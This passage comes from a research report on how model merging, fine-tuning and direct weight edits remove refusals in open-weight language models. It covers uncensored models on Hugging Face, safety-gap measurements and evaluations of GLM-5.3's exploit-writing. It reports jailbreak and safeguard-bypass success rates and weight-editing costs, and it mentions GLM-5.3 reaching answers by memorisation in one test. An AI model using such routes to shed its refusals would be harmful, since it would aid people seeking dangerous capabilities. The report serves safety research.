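| Starting model | Test | Before merging | With maths donor | With refusal-removed donor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Static | 20% | 10% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Stock phrasings | 76% | 70% | 72% |
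| Qwen2.5-14B | Static | 8% | 14% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Stock phrasings | 54% | 70% | 70% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Static | 2% | 2% | 14% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Stock phrasings | 64% | 60% | 58% |
| Phi-4-mini | Static | 12% | 14% | 42% |
| Phi-4-mini | Stock phrasings | 16% | 14% | 72% |

The smaller Qwen and Gemma models were easy to attack before merging, and merging barely changed that. Even a donor model whose refusals had been removed made no clear difference, because the starting models had little resistance to lose. Someone who attacked only the merged models might have blamed merging for a weakness the starting models already had.

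Phi-4-mini is a clear exception. It resisted the stock phrasings before merging and after a merge with the maths donor, but the refusal-removed donor raised the rate from 16% to 72%, so in this case the merge did create the weakness. The larger Qwen falls in between. Both donors raised its rate from 54% to 70%, but that is a difference of only eight answers out of 50 and could be chance. Its static rate with the maths donor also rose, from 8% to 14% on the full 400 requests, which is less likely to be chance.

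Ma and colleagues also used a small language model as an attacker to steer Qwen towards harmful answers over several turns of conversation. This worked on 20% of requests before merging and 14% after a merge with the donor whose refusals had been removed. The merged model answered 46% of harmful requests when asked directly, so the 14% reflects the attacker's weakness more than the model's safety.

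### Merging a tuned model back toward its pretrained version

Some developers might merge a tuned model with its pretrained version to make it more reliable. Pretrained models tend to be well calibrated, meaning they are right about 70% of the time when they assign 70% probability to an answer. Instruction and safety tuning makes models overconfident. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, found that merging the two versions restored much of the calibration and often gave higher accuracy than either version alone.

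They also tested how this affected safety, using Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. ToxiGen concerns toxic statements about groups of people, and a higher score is safer. WMDP uses multiple-choice questions to measure knowledge that could help someone cause serious harm. The last column below, from their main experiments, shows how often the model followed explicit instructions about things like length and format.

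| Share of tuned Gemma in the merge | ToxiGen safety score | Hazardous knowledge | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (pretrained model) | 43.2 | 56.2% | 19.4% |
| 50% | 43.3 | 58.8% | 47.5% |
| 70% | 54.6 | 58.5% | 55.5% |
| 90% | 58.2 | 58.3% | 76.2% |
| 100% (tuned model) | 86.4 | 56.4% | 77.1% |

Mixing 10% of the pretrained model into the tuned model lowered the safety score by about two-thirds of the difference between the two models' scores. Hazardous knowledge hardly changed at any mixing ratio, which fits the evidence that safety tuning leaves a model's knowledge in place.

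Hu and colleagues argue that such merges add no new risk to the public because the pretrained model is already available to anyone. They call this model the "Safety Floor" and reason that any blend of the two versions must be at least as safe.

Their own figures do not quite support this. All nine Qwen merges scored between 57.8 and 59.3 on ToxiGen, slightly below the pretrained model's 60.3. Every Gemma merge also scored higher on hazardous knowledge than both of its parents, by up to 2.6 points over the pretrained model. These gaps are small and may be noise. But merging does not guarantee a score between those of the two parents, as the TIES merges by Yang and colleagues show.

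More importantly, the argument ignores usefulness. The pretrained Gemma followed only 19.4% of instructions, which makes it a poor assistant for any purpose, including a harmful one. The merge with 90% of the tuned model followed 76.2%, almost as many as the tuned model, yet it had lost most of the gain in safety score. A person with harmful aims might well prefer it to the pretrained model. Merging in the same proportions reduced Qwen's usefulness more, cutting the share of instructions it followed from 71.4% to 56.8%.

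Besides the pretrained model, such a person could download a model whose refusals have been removed. If that model is as capable as the merged one, the merge adds little to what is already available. This is a better defence of Hu and colleagues' conclusion than the one they give, but it depends on which refusal-removed models hosting sites offer and how well those models work.

The tuned model is the relevant comparison for a developer who merges the two versions to improve calibration and then offers the result to the public. The merged model scored 58.2 on ToxiGen, down from 86.4 for the tuned model. Hu and colleagues warn that anyone using their method should run thorough safety tests first.

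Neither test measures refusals directly. A model can avoid toxic statements about groups and still explain how to commit a crime, and a multiple-choice test measures what a model knows, not whether it would help with a harmful request. The ToxiGen scores also stay at 43.2 or 43.3 from the pretrained Gemma up to an even blend, so the test may be unable to distinguish between these models. To settle the safety-floor argument, researchers would need to give the pretrained model, the tuned model and the blends the same harmful requests, then judge whether each model refuses and how useful its answers are.

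### Reconciling the results

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from differences in how safe the donor models were. Hammoud and colleagues' specialists gave unsafe replies to 35% and 52% of prompts before merging, so their results are closer to Ma and colleagues' refusal-removed merges than to the maths merges. By contrast, Choudhary and colleagues used a donor trained specifically to refuse, and their merged models kept most of their refusals.

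The evidence suggests that a well-meaning user who adds an ordinary skill to a well-tuned model loses little or no safety. In Ma and colleagues' static tests, the increases on such models were at most 8 points. The risk is greater when the starting model is weakly tuned, as Mistral is, or when the developer of the specialist model paid little attention to refusals. The latter case is realistic, because Hammoud and colleagues took their specialist models from public releases.

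The choice of test can affect measured safety more than a merge does. Mistral-7B gave unsafe replies to 8.5% of Hammoud and colleagues' prompts, while the next version of the same model answered 48% of Ma and colleagues' requests. Different prompts and judges probably explain most of that gap, which is larger than the effect of most of the merges. Comparing results on the same test before and after a merge is therefore more informative than any absolute rate.

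All of this evidence comes from a small number of donors and from models released in 2025 or earlier. Most of the merges that researchers tested for refusals had between 7 and 14 billion weights, and the largest had 32 billion. Some research on merging for skill has used larger models. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, built 10,866 merged models with up to 72 billion weights, although *MergeBench* (2025) stops at 9 billion. Wang, Gu and colleagues judged their models mainly by how well they predicted text in subjects such as algebra, chemistry and programming, and did not test refusals.

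Wang and colleagues found that larger models were easier to merge and that the differences between methods shrank as models grew. The same may not hold for safety, since in Yang and colleagues' results the choice of method still made a 40-point difference to harmful answers at 32 billion weights. These researchers built the merges they tested, so their results do not show the safety of the merged models that people download from public sites.

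## Models with refusals removed on public hosting sites

Hugging Face hosts thousands of models whose publishers say they have removed or weakened refusals. A small share of these are merges. Most are fine-tuned models, direct edits of another model's weights, or compressed copies of models that already rarely refused.

### A search by keyword

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched the names, tags and descriptions of models on Hugging Face for 18 keywords, such as "uncensored", and filtered out models that do not generate text. By 9 September 2025, the search had found 8,608 repositories (the pages that hold a model's files) from 1,303 accounts. They made up less than half a percent of the more than two million models on the site.

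The search was too broad because one of its keywords, "roleplay", also describes ordinary companion chatbots that still refuse harmful requests. A keyword search also misses altered models with unremarkable names and descriptions.

The number of new repositories per month grew most in the second half of 2024, with jumps after major open-weight releases. Growth then slowed, which Sokhansanj links to a shortage of notable new models to alter. Versions of Meta's Llama were the most common, at 4,386, but the share based on Alibaba's Qwen rose from 16.6% of repositories created before March 2025 to 32.1% of later ones. The share based on Microsoft's Phi fell from 3.5% to 1.4%, and Sokhansanj suggests this is because Phi's refusals are harder to remove. Falling popularity could explain the drop just as well, and in Ma and colleagues' experiments, merging Phi-4-mini with a model whose refusals had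 been removed did weaken Phi-4-mini's refusals.

The top five accounts received 60.6% of all recorded downloads, and the top 20 received 85.8%. One account held 1,593 of the 8,608 repositories. The busiest publishers appear to be individuals or small teams who convert models in bulk, so many of the repositories are probably repackaged copies of a smaller number of models.

Most of these models suit home computers. The most common size is about 8 billion weights, which takes up roughly 16 gigabytes and fits on a good consumer graphics card. At least 53.5% of the repositories contain files in GGUF, a format designed for consumer hardware. Almost half were labelled as compressed, meaning that each weight is stored less precisely to save memory, but these accounted for only 10.1% of downloads. The true share may be higher, because Sokhansanj counted unlabelled models as uncompressed.

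Sokhansanj also tested 20 of the altered models and five unaltered ones on 50 unsafe prompts. An automated judge scored the answers, and the compliance rates include both full and partial compliance. The judge's classifications matched Sokhansanj's own on 99.3% of a sample of 300 answers. The altered models complied with 80.0% of the prompts on average, compared with 19.2% for the unaltered ones. On prompts that asked for harmful instructions, such as a phishing script, compliance rose from about zero to more than 75%. Larger models were not consistently more compliant than smaller ones. The altered models could still give coherent answers, and only about 3% of their answers were errors or nonsense.

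The gap is large, but its exact size depends on the models and prompts. The five unaltered models were not the parents of all 20 altered ones, and one of the five complied with 39% of the prompts. Some prompts tested Chinese rules on political content, including one that asked for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty, a request many people would not consider unsafe.

The most compliant of the 20 models was a merge, and it refused less often than one of its parents, which was also tested. Sokhansanj gave no separate count of merges.

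### Tracing models by descent

In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) used the relationships between models to find ones that rarely refuse. They collected 17,104 models from Hugging Face, mostly through keyword searches, and 1,309 related datasets. They then linked each model to the models and data it came from, whether through fine-tuning, merging, compression or copying.

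Next, they labelled 1,218 models as uncensored and the same number as safety-tuned, based on the publishers' descriptions. They trained a neural network on these examples to classify the rest from their descriptions and links. For instance, if somebody had fine-tuned an uncensored model on harmful text, the network could classify the result as uncensored even if its description did not say so.

By July 2025, this method had flagged 11,598 models. Lin and colleagues tested 84 of them with 55 harmful requests each. These 84 models answered 69% of the requests without a stock refusal phrase, compared with 23% for 22 safety-tuned models.

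However, not all of the 11,598 models had their refusals removed. Lin and colleagues counted any model without proper safeguards, including pretrained models that never had refusals to remove. The three most downloaded models on their list are official releases by the French developer Mistral. Their combined 42.5 million downloads, roughly a quarter of the list's total, are not evidence of demand for models with their refusals removed.

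### Merges compared with other routes

Lin and colleagues worked out how publishers had made 98% of the flagged models. They also tested twelve models made by each method, along with their parent models. The percentages below are the share of harmful requests that the models answered without a refusal phrase.

| Route | Models found | Parent models | Resulting models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training or fine-tuning | 1,620 | 20.6% | 77.6% |
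| Merging | 744 | 62.5% | 65.8% |
| Direct edits to the weights | 548 | 12.5% | 68.0% |
| Compression | 8,647 | 71.9% | 68.1% |

Three-quarters of the models on the list are compressed copies. Merges make up about a quarter of the rest. They are less than half as common as fine-tuned models but more common than direct edits. The real share of merges is somewhat higher, because a compressed copy of a merge is counted as a compressed copy.

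Fine-tuning and direct edits made models that usually refused harmful requests usually answer them. The merges answered about as many harmful requests as their parents, which already answered most of them. One merge answered 58% of requests, while its two parents answered 85% and 47%. Publishers therefore seem to use merging mainly to combine a model that rarely refuses with another model's skills, such as reasoning or storytelling. The sample is only twelve merges, but it suggests that typical public merges of this kind differ from those in Ma and colleagues' experiments, which always started from a safety-tuned model.

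Neither study shows how often merging weakens refusals by accident, because both relied mainly on labels that advertise a lack of refusals. If someone merged models to improve their maths skill and didn't notice that the result was less safe, that model would probably not appear in either count.

### Newer counts

The US broadcaster NPR reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 directly edited models, up from about 600 in 2024. The story, *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), carried by WYSU, also cites research by NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, which found that directly edited models now outnumber those that lost their refusals in other ways. If so, merging probably accounts for a smaller share of models with refusals removed than it did in 2025. NPR's count may include compressed copies,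 so it is not comparable with the 548 direct edits that Lin and colleagues found.

The latest figure, for July 2026, is more than 6,500 models tagged as having no refusals, according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the online publication Transformer.

| Date | Count | Models included | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 11,598 | Models without safeguards, including some pretrained models | Lin and colleagues |
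| September 2025 | 8,608 | Text-generating models that matched any of 18 keywords | Sokhansanj |
| May 2026 | Over 6,000 | Directly edited models | NPR |
| July 2026 | More than 6,500 | Models with tags for removed refusals | Stokel-Walker |

Each count uses a different definition, and the later ones are narrower, so these totals are not evidence of a decline. Only NPR's comparison with 2024 tracks a single category over time, and it shows a tenfold increase.

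Such models are still a tiny part of the site. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a November 2026 scan in which a malware researcher covered all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The 6,500 tagged models would be about 0.2% of that number.

### Use in commercial and criminal services

Lin and colleagues also looked for the flagged models in third-party web applications. They started with 853 applications from AI directories and narrowed these to 188 that seemed to offer uncensored text. They could identify the underlying models for 65, and 52 of those used at least one flagged model. Thirty-seven of those 52 offered sexual role-play, and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. One role-play service had more than 14,000 active users and charged $19.99 a month or more. Journalists had reported that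 it hosted prompts involving child sexual abuse.

On GitHub, 229 projects used flagged models. Most had benign purposes, such as processing documents or running a voice assistant. Lin and colleagues classed 14 as malicious, all of which were for sexual role-play or storytelling.

Only 32 of the 16,106 listings they collected from underground forums were about flagged models. Twenty of these promoted applications built on them. In the other 12, experienced users gave advice on building a private alternative to commercial criminal chatbots.

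This is good evidence that some sellers offer such models for criminal purposes. But Lin and colleagues did not measure how many crimes people committed with them, or whether the models helped more than other tools would have. Their category of malicious services also includes sexual role-play in general, much of which is legal in many countries. The ten hacking services and the forum listings are closer to what most people would call cybercrime.

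Paid access to refusal-removed models has since become more open. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 (2026) reported in *AI安全擔憂之際* that by early September 2026 a US start-up was selling access to one built on a recent Chinese open-weight model. The start-up markets it for offensive security work and for testing AI agents, and says the model will not produce text about child sexual abuse or self-harm. Hosted access means customers do not have to run a large model themselves, and it lets the company monitor use and close accounts.

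### What downloads and tags cannot show

Hugging Face's download counts are a poor guide to the number of users. Someone who runs a model on a new cloud machine each day may download it every time, and a company can download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers. The 43.1 million downloads that Sokhansanj recorded are only slightly more than the 38.4 million for a single ordinary Qwen model. Download figures were unavailable for almost 10% of the repositories.

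Tags record what publishers claim about their models. One public model that Ma and colleagues tested refused about as often as the original, although its publisher had tried to remove the refusals. A count of tagged models therefore includes some that still refuse most harmful requests.

Download counts and tags do not show what people do with a model, and its developer cannot monitor use on private computers. Evidence of misuse is therefore mostly anecdotal. NPR describes a person in a pro-Islamic State chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. It also describes a cybercrime forum user who recommended a refusal-removal tool to someone planning scam calls. It is not known whether a crime followed in either case.

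The campaign group Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI gave operational help, linked to more than 70 deaths, according to *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an article in a counterterrorism journal. The total covers at least 11 AI tools and does not separate refusal-removed models from ordinary chatbots, so it does not show whether removing refusals contributed to the attacks. NPR notes that people have used popular chatbots to plan mass violence even with safeguards in place.

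In April 2026, NCITE let members of Congress ask models with their refusals removed about attacks and explosives. NCITE (2026) reported that the models gave detailed answers, including one on how to kidnap a member of Congress. The demonstration confirmed that these models comply and are easy to get, but it was not evidence of how often attackers use them.

The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that misuse is rare. *Guardrails Under Test* points out that running a model on private hardware creates no user account or provider logs, so investigators may never learn that an attacker used one. But without these records, nobody can use the number of available models to estimate how much harm they cause.

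### Reasons for using them

Security testers need models that will discuss attacks. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that unrestricted models help professionals investigate vulnerabilities, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of Stokel-Walker's article. An NCITE researcher told NPR that law enforcement agencies might use altered models to simulate terrorist attacks.

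Other users object to models that refuse too much. Some safety tuning does cause this problem, as with Choudhary and colleagues' refusal donor. The developer of one removal tool also objects on principle, and told NPR that a very small group of companies decides what is acceptable. The developer believes that keeping unrestricted models from the public while powerful people have them would entrench existing power.

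何 reports that the same developer says most demand comes from legitimate research. The available data do not support this, but they do not suggest that most demand is criminal either. Lin and colleagues searched publishers' descriptions for intended uses and found 3,446 models for sexual role-play, compared with 413 for offensive cybersecurity. Publishers advertised the largest group, 5,056 models, only for uncensored content in general. Users may have purposes other than those advertised.

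Woodward is concerned about mass distribution. He told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove refusals themselves, but a public site makes the finished model available to everyone, including people who lack the skill or patience to alter one. This argument is somewhat weaker now that, according to NPR, an automated tool can remove refusals in minutes. It still applies to the largest models, which take far more computing power to alter and run.

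Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits of models with refusals removed do not outweigh the risks, partly because publishers lose control of a model once they release it. Andrew Arditi, whose research traced refusal to a single direction in a model's activity, would prefer users to be able to customise a model without removing all of its safeguards.

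## What a model can do once its refusals are gone

How much harm a model can do without refusals depends on its abilities. A model that agrees to help with a cyberattack may still be too weak to write code that works. The attack success rates in merging experiments measure how often a model gives a harmful answer, but they are a poor guide to how much that answer would help someone.

### Measuring the safety gap

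The safety gap is the difference in harmful capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured it for two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. They work at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. For each model, they estimated:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

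Accuracy is the share of questions that the model gets right on WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge that Hu and colleagues also used. The questions themselves are harmless. The researchers took the option to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer, so refusals could not lower its accuracy. Compliance is the share of openly harmful requests that the model answers, as judged by an automated system. A model scores zero overall if it always refuses or has no hazardous knowledge.

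The compliance test had 312 requests about chemical weapons. The table compares each Llama model with a version that the researchers fine-tuned on a few dozen harmful examples. The last three columns come from multiplying and subtracting the researchers' rounded figures.

| Weights | Accuracy, before and after | Compliance, before and after | Capability before | Capability after | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
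| 1 billion | 40%, 40% | 3%, 55% | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| 3 billion | 46%, 46% | 5%, 63% | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| 8 billion | 53%, 55% | 2%, 75% | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 70 billion | 65%, 65% | 21%, 82% | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| 405 billion | 73%, 74% | 6%, 86% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.59 |

Removing refusals hardly changed accuracy. With safeguards, the largest model scored 0.04 and the smallest 0.01, so testing the official releases would have shown little difference between them. Once the safeguards were removed, the largest scored almost three times as high as the smallest. Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that developers should also test their models with the safeguards removed. At the time, they found no public evidence that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek did so.

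The product probably understates the effect of size. Random guessing scores 25% on a test with four options per question, so part of the smallest model's 40% is luck. If a model guesses at random on every question it cannot answer, 40% accuracy means it can answer about 20% of the questions without guessing, and 74% means it can answer about 65%.

Dombrowski and colleagues report that the gap between a model's scores with and without safeguards widens with size, but it does not widen at every step. The 70-billion-parameter model is more capable without safeguards than the 8-billion one, but its gap is the same because it already complied with 21% of the requests before anyone altered it. An earlier 70-billion version complied with 41%, and its gap was only 0.24, smaller than that of the 3-billion model. A small gap can therefore mean that the safeguards were weak to begin with, so the score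 without safeguards is more useful than the gap for judging misuse.

The Qwen models show the same effect. When the researchers edited the weights directly, the chemistry gap was 0.08 for the model with 1.5 billion weights and 0.50 for the one with 32 billion. Much of that difference is because the smaller model already complied with 67% of the requests, while the larger complied with 18%.

Direct edits also did less damage to the models' other abilities than fine-tuning did. An edited version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama complied with 99% of the chemistry requests and answered trivia questions about as well as before. Fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter model on harmful examples cut its trivia score from 93% to 70%. The more capable 405-billion-parameter model lost only five points from the same kind of training.

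Fine-tuning on harmless examples also weakened refusals. After training on 50 such examples, the 8-billion-parameter Llama complied with 80% of the chemistry requests, up from 2%, even though the dataset the examples came from contains many refusals of harmful requests.

These scores are rough estimates. Accuracy and compliance were measured on different questions, so multiplying the two assumes that a model is as accurate on harmful chemistry questions as on harmless ones. Dombrowski and colleagues note that the product is too high if this is wrong. In a related post, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, FAR.AI reduced the mismatch by rewording questions from the accuracy test as open-ended requests, and compliance again rose sharply once the safeguards were gone. Neither version tests whether someone could make a weapon with the model's help, which would also take materials and practical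 skill.

### The release of GLM-5.3

Researchers can measure harmful capability more directly in cybersecurity, because they can run a model's attack code on an isolated computer and see whether it works. In August 2026, the Chinese developer Z.ai, also called Zhipu, released an open-weight model that soon went through several such tests.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) that Z.ai considered the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. During that time, only selected security partners would have access.

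Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. The model's new skill came from this later training, not from a larger network. GLM-5.3 has the same 700-billion-weight base model as GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). At the precision common for smaller models, 700 billion weights take up about 1,400 gigabytes, so few people could run the model at home.

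Z.ai described three layers of protection: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks. Critics told the journalists Baptista and Chen that such safeguards become harder to enforce once other people can download and alter a model. Only the trained refusals come with the downloaded weights. In July, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government evaluator within the standards agency NIST, had already found that GLM-5.2 may be harder to trick with prompts than other Chinese open-weight models. But it warned that people who host such models themselves can still get around the safeguards (NIST, 2026).

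A researcher at Concordia AI praised the delay, saying they knew of no Chinese developer that had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying a release of weights, according to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Concordia AI is not a neutral observer, since it co-wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* with Z.ai.

### What the evaluators found

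Four outside evaluations appeared within about six weeks. Three used ExploitBench, which contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model must write an exploit, or code that takes advantage of a flaw. The benchmark runs the code and awards up to 16 points for what it achieves.

| Published in 2026 | Evaluator | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 17 September | CAISI | About 9.8 out of 16 on ExploitBench, counting the best of three attempts |
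| 29 September | Anthropic | Complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench |
| Late October | Irregular, a security research firm | 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios completed at least once |
| 30 October | Japan's AI Safety Institute | 8.34 out of 16 on ExploitBench, with one attempt per flaw |

CAISI found that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks at the time. Its score of 9.8 is about 61% of the maximum. NIST had earlier reported 32% for Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, which had outperformed GLM-5.2.

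Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with its own Claude Mythos Preview, which it had restricted to selected organisations in April because of the model's hacking ability. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview produced complete exploits in 56 of 410 attempts (13.7%) and GLM-5.3 in 50 (12.2%). The difference is small enough to be chance. On a second test, which required full control over a program's execution, Mythos Preview succeeded in 6% of tasks, GLM-5.3 in 4% and GLM-5.2 in none.

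Anthropic also tested GLM-5.3's safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got around them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Because the techniques were used on both GLM-5.3 and Claude, the figures probably describe attacks that leave the weights unchanged. Altering the weights can also remove the model's refusals, and Vonk puts the cost at about $1,200. Altered versions were already circulating by the end of September, according to Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3, le modèle open-weight de Zhipu, égale presque Claude* (2026), a machine-written summary of an article in The Decoder.

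Irregular tested the official, unaltered release of GLM-5.3, and the model refused none of the tasks. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in the three completed scenarios, the model carried an attack through several dependent stages to reach its target in a simulated network. This was Irregular's strongest result for an open-weight model, although *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

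GLM-5.3 refused nothing in Irregular's tests, so removing its safeguards would have changed little on these tasks. Its safety gap there would be small despite its high capability, as is true to a lesser extent of the 70-billion-parameter Llama models. The lack of refusals is not necessarily a fault, because Z.ai wants the model to help with authorised security testing, and some of the scenarios may have looked like that.

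Japan's AI Safety Institute nearly underestimated GLM-5.3's ability to write exploit code. On 2 October, it had reported, based on a test of GLM-5.2, that advanced exploit-writing had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. When it then tested GLM-5.3, the new model averaged 0.61 points, below GLM-5.2's 2.80. *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 had submitted no code for scoring on 32 of the 41 flaws. After the institute corrected how its software passed information to the model, GLM-5.3 averaged 8.34 and GLM-5.2 averaged 3.37.

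In the corrected test, GLM-5.3 reached the most advanced level on eight flaws, GLM-5.2 on none and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on one. The run cost an estimated $679, or about $17 per flaw. The earlier error shows how easily an evaluator can underestimate a model. The institute warns that failing to find a capability under one set of conditions does not prove it is absent, especially when attackers can change the tools and instructions as they like.

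Other comparisons put open-weight models only months behind closed ones. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Barry found that GLM-5.3 scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on narrow cyber tasks as a Claude model from February.

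### The dispute over the danger

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this debate, because it sells access to closed models and restrictions on open-weight models would remove some of its competition. But government evaluators in two countries also found that GLM-5.3 can write working exploits, so that finding does not depend on Anthropic. Z.ai's own ExploitBench score, about 8.70, is slightly higher than the Japanese evaluators' score.

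There is less evidence on safeguards. The 64% to 100% range comes from Anthropic alone, although it is consistent with Irregular's tests, in which the model refused nothing. The comparison with Claude is also between a hosted model and one that anyone can run privately, and that difference would remain even if Z.ai had trained stronger refusals.

It is uncertain how far the test results carry over to real attacks. ExploitBench uses published flaws, so a model's training data may have included the fixes or even the exploits. It also runs V8 on its own, whereas an attacker would have to get past further barriers in a complete browser. Irregular found signs of memorisation in a separate test, where GLM-5.3 had to find flaws that the testers had planted in open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model reconstructed original code from memory, which could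 help it spot the testers' changes.

Memorisation cannot explain every result. Vonk reports that an Anthropic researcher let GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of human attention. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack that could read a visitor's files. This was one trial by a competitor, but it avoids two of ExploitBench's main weaknesses because the flaws were new and the target was a whole browser.

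The AI researcher Nathan Lambert disputed the alarm in *The cyber risk discourse is broken*, a 6 October post in his newsletter Interconnects. More than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, he saw little public evidence of serious attacks using the model, and he thought this weakened the case for banning open-weight models (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*).

Lambert's observation is good evidence against an immediate wave of attacks that investigators could trace to the model. It is weaker evidence against quieter misuse, because victims may take months to discover an intrusion and working exploit code may not reveal which model wrote it. Japan's AI Safety Institute cites a report of attackers who installed an open-weight model on cloud computers they had taken over, though this does not show that attackers have used GLM-5.3. Anthropic's tests measured what the model could do, so they could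 not predict how many people would use it for attacks.

The same abilities also help defenders. Z.ai said it used GLM-5.3 to find 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). The company argues that small security teams and open-source developers should have such tools too, and Fasano and colleagues accept that the model can help people secure their systems. They disagree about who benefits more. An attacker can use a flaw as soon as the model finds it, while a defender also has to write a fix and get people to install it. Z.ai's two-week delay gave selected defenders only a short head start. OpenAI and Anthropic instead continue to require registration for their models most capable of exploiting flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

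### Consequences for merging

GLM-5.3's safeguards were weak enough that someone who wanted to misuse the model could get around its refusals with simple techniques, or remove them by editing the weights directly, without a donor model. The case is therefore not evidence that merging is dangerous at this scale. The largest merges that researchers have tested for refusals had 32 billion weights, less than a twentieth of GLM-5.3's 700 billion.

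The starting model's capability matters for merging too. If a merge weakens refusals without adding harmful skills, the extra capability it can expose is at most roughly the safety gap. A merge could therefore do far more damage to a capable model that refuses reliably than to one that already complies with most harmful requests and so has little left to expose.

Suppose, for example, that a merge raised the 405-billion-parameter Llama model's compliance with chemistry requests from 6% to 30% and left its accuracy at 73%. Its effective dangerous capability would be 0.73 × 0.30, or 0.22, the same as that of the 1-billion-parameter model after its refusals were deliberately removed. By this measure the two models would be equally dangerous, even though the larger model's attack success rate would be 30% and the smaller model's is 55%.

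A merge can also change a model's accuracy. It may make the model less dangerous by breaking it, or more dangerous by adding a donor's knowledge. Ma and colleagues did not test their merged models for hazardous knowledge, and Hu and colleagues did not test theirs for refusals, so neither study's results are enough to calculate a safety gap. Running both tests on the same merged models would be straightforward.

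## Merging methods that preserve refusals

The six methods below are designed to add a skill by merging without losing refusals. Some choose the merge coefficients to preserve refusals, while others repair a fine-tuned model or filter its changes before adding them. All six reduced harmful answers on static tests, but some also lost much of the skill the developer wanted, and only one has results under adaptive attack.

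### Adding refusals to the search for coefficients

Hammoud and colleagues chose merge settings with an automatic search that made their models refuse less often, partly because the search's examples included no refusals. To address this, they treated refusal as one more skill and added examples of it.

One merging method builds half of its data from refusals. Every model in the merge answers a set of generated harmful questions, and a classifier picks out the refusals. The method keeps one refusal per question, chosen at random, and discards any question that no model refuses. For the other half of the data, each specialist model writes questions in its own subject and answers them.

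The search then tries out merge coefficients, builds each merged model and measures how well it predicts the stored answers. It looks for the lowest value of:

total loss = safety loss + α × skill loss

Each loss falls as the merged model assigns a higher probability to the stored answers, and α sets how much the specialist subject counts relative to refusals. Hammoud and colleagues used an α of 0.3 and ran the search for 100 rounds, each trying settings close to the best so far. The table shows the results with DARE-TIES.

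| | Llama pair: safe replies | Llama pair: biology accuracy | Mistral pair: safe replies | Mistral pair: science accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 97.9% | 68.9% | 91.5% | 49.6% |
| Manual search | 89.3% | 74.1% | 72.9% | 53.3% |
| Automatic search, skill examples only | 80.1% | 73.8% | 60.6% | 51.7% |
| Automatic search with refusals added | 96.1% | 73.8% | 78.3% | 54.0% |

Adding refusals raised the share of safe replies by 16 points for the Llama pair and 18 for the Mistral pair, without reducing accuracy. The gain over a careful manual search was smaller, about 7 and 5 points. The best Mistral merge still gave unsafe replies to 21.7% of the prompts, compared with 8.5% for Mistral itself.

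The search sets only a handful of coefficients, so it can find the best available blend of the models but cannot add new behaviour. If every blend that keeps the skill also loses refusals, the search will not help. At least one of the models must also refuse reliably, or there are no good refusals to copy. Hammoud and colleagues therefore recommend testing the safety of every model before merging.

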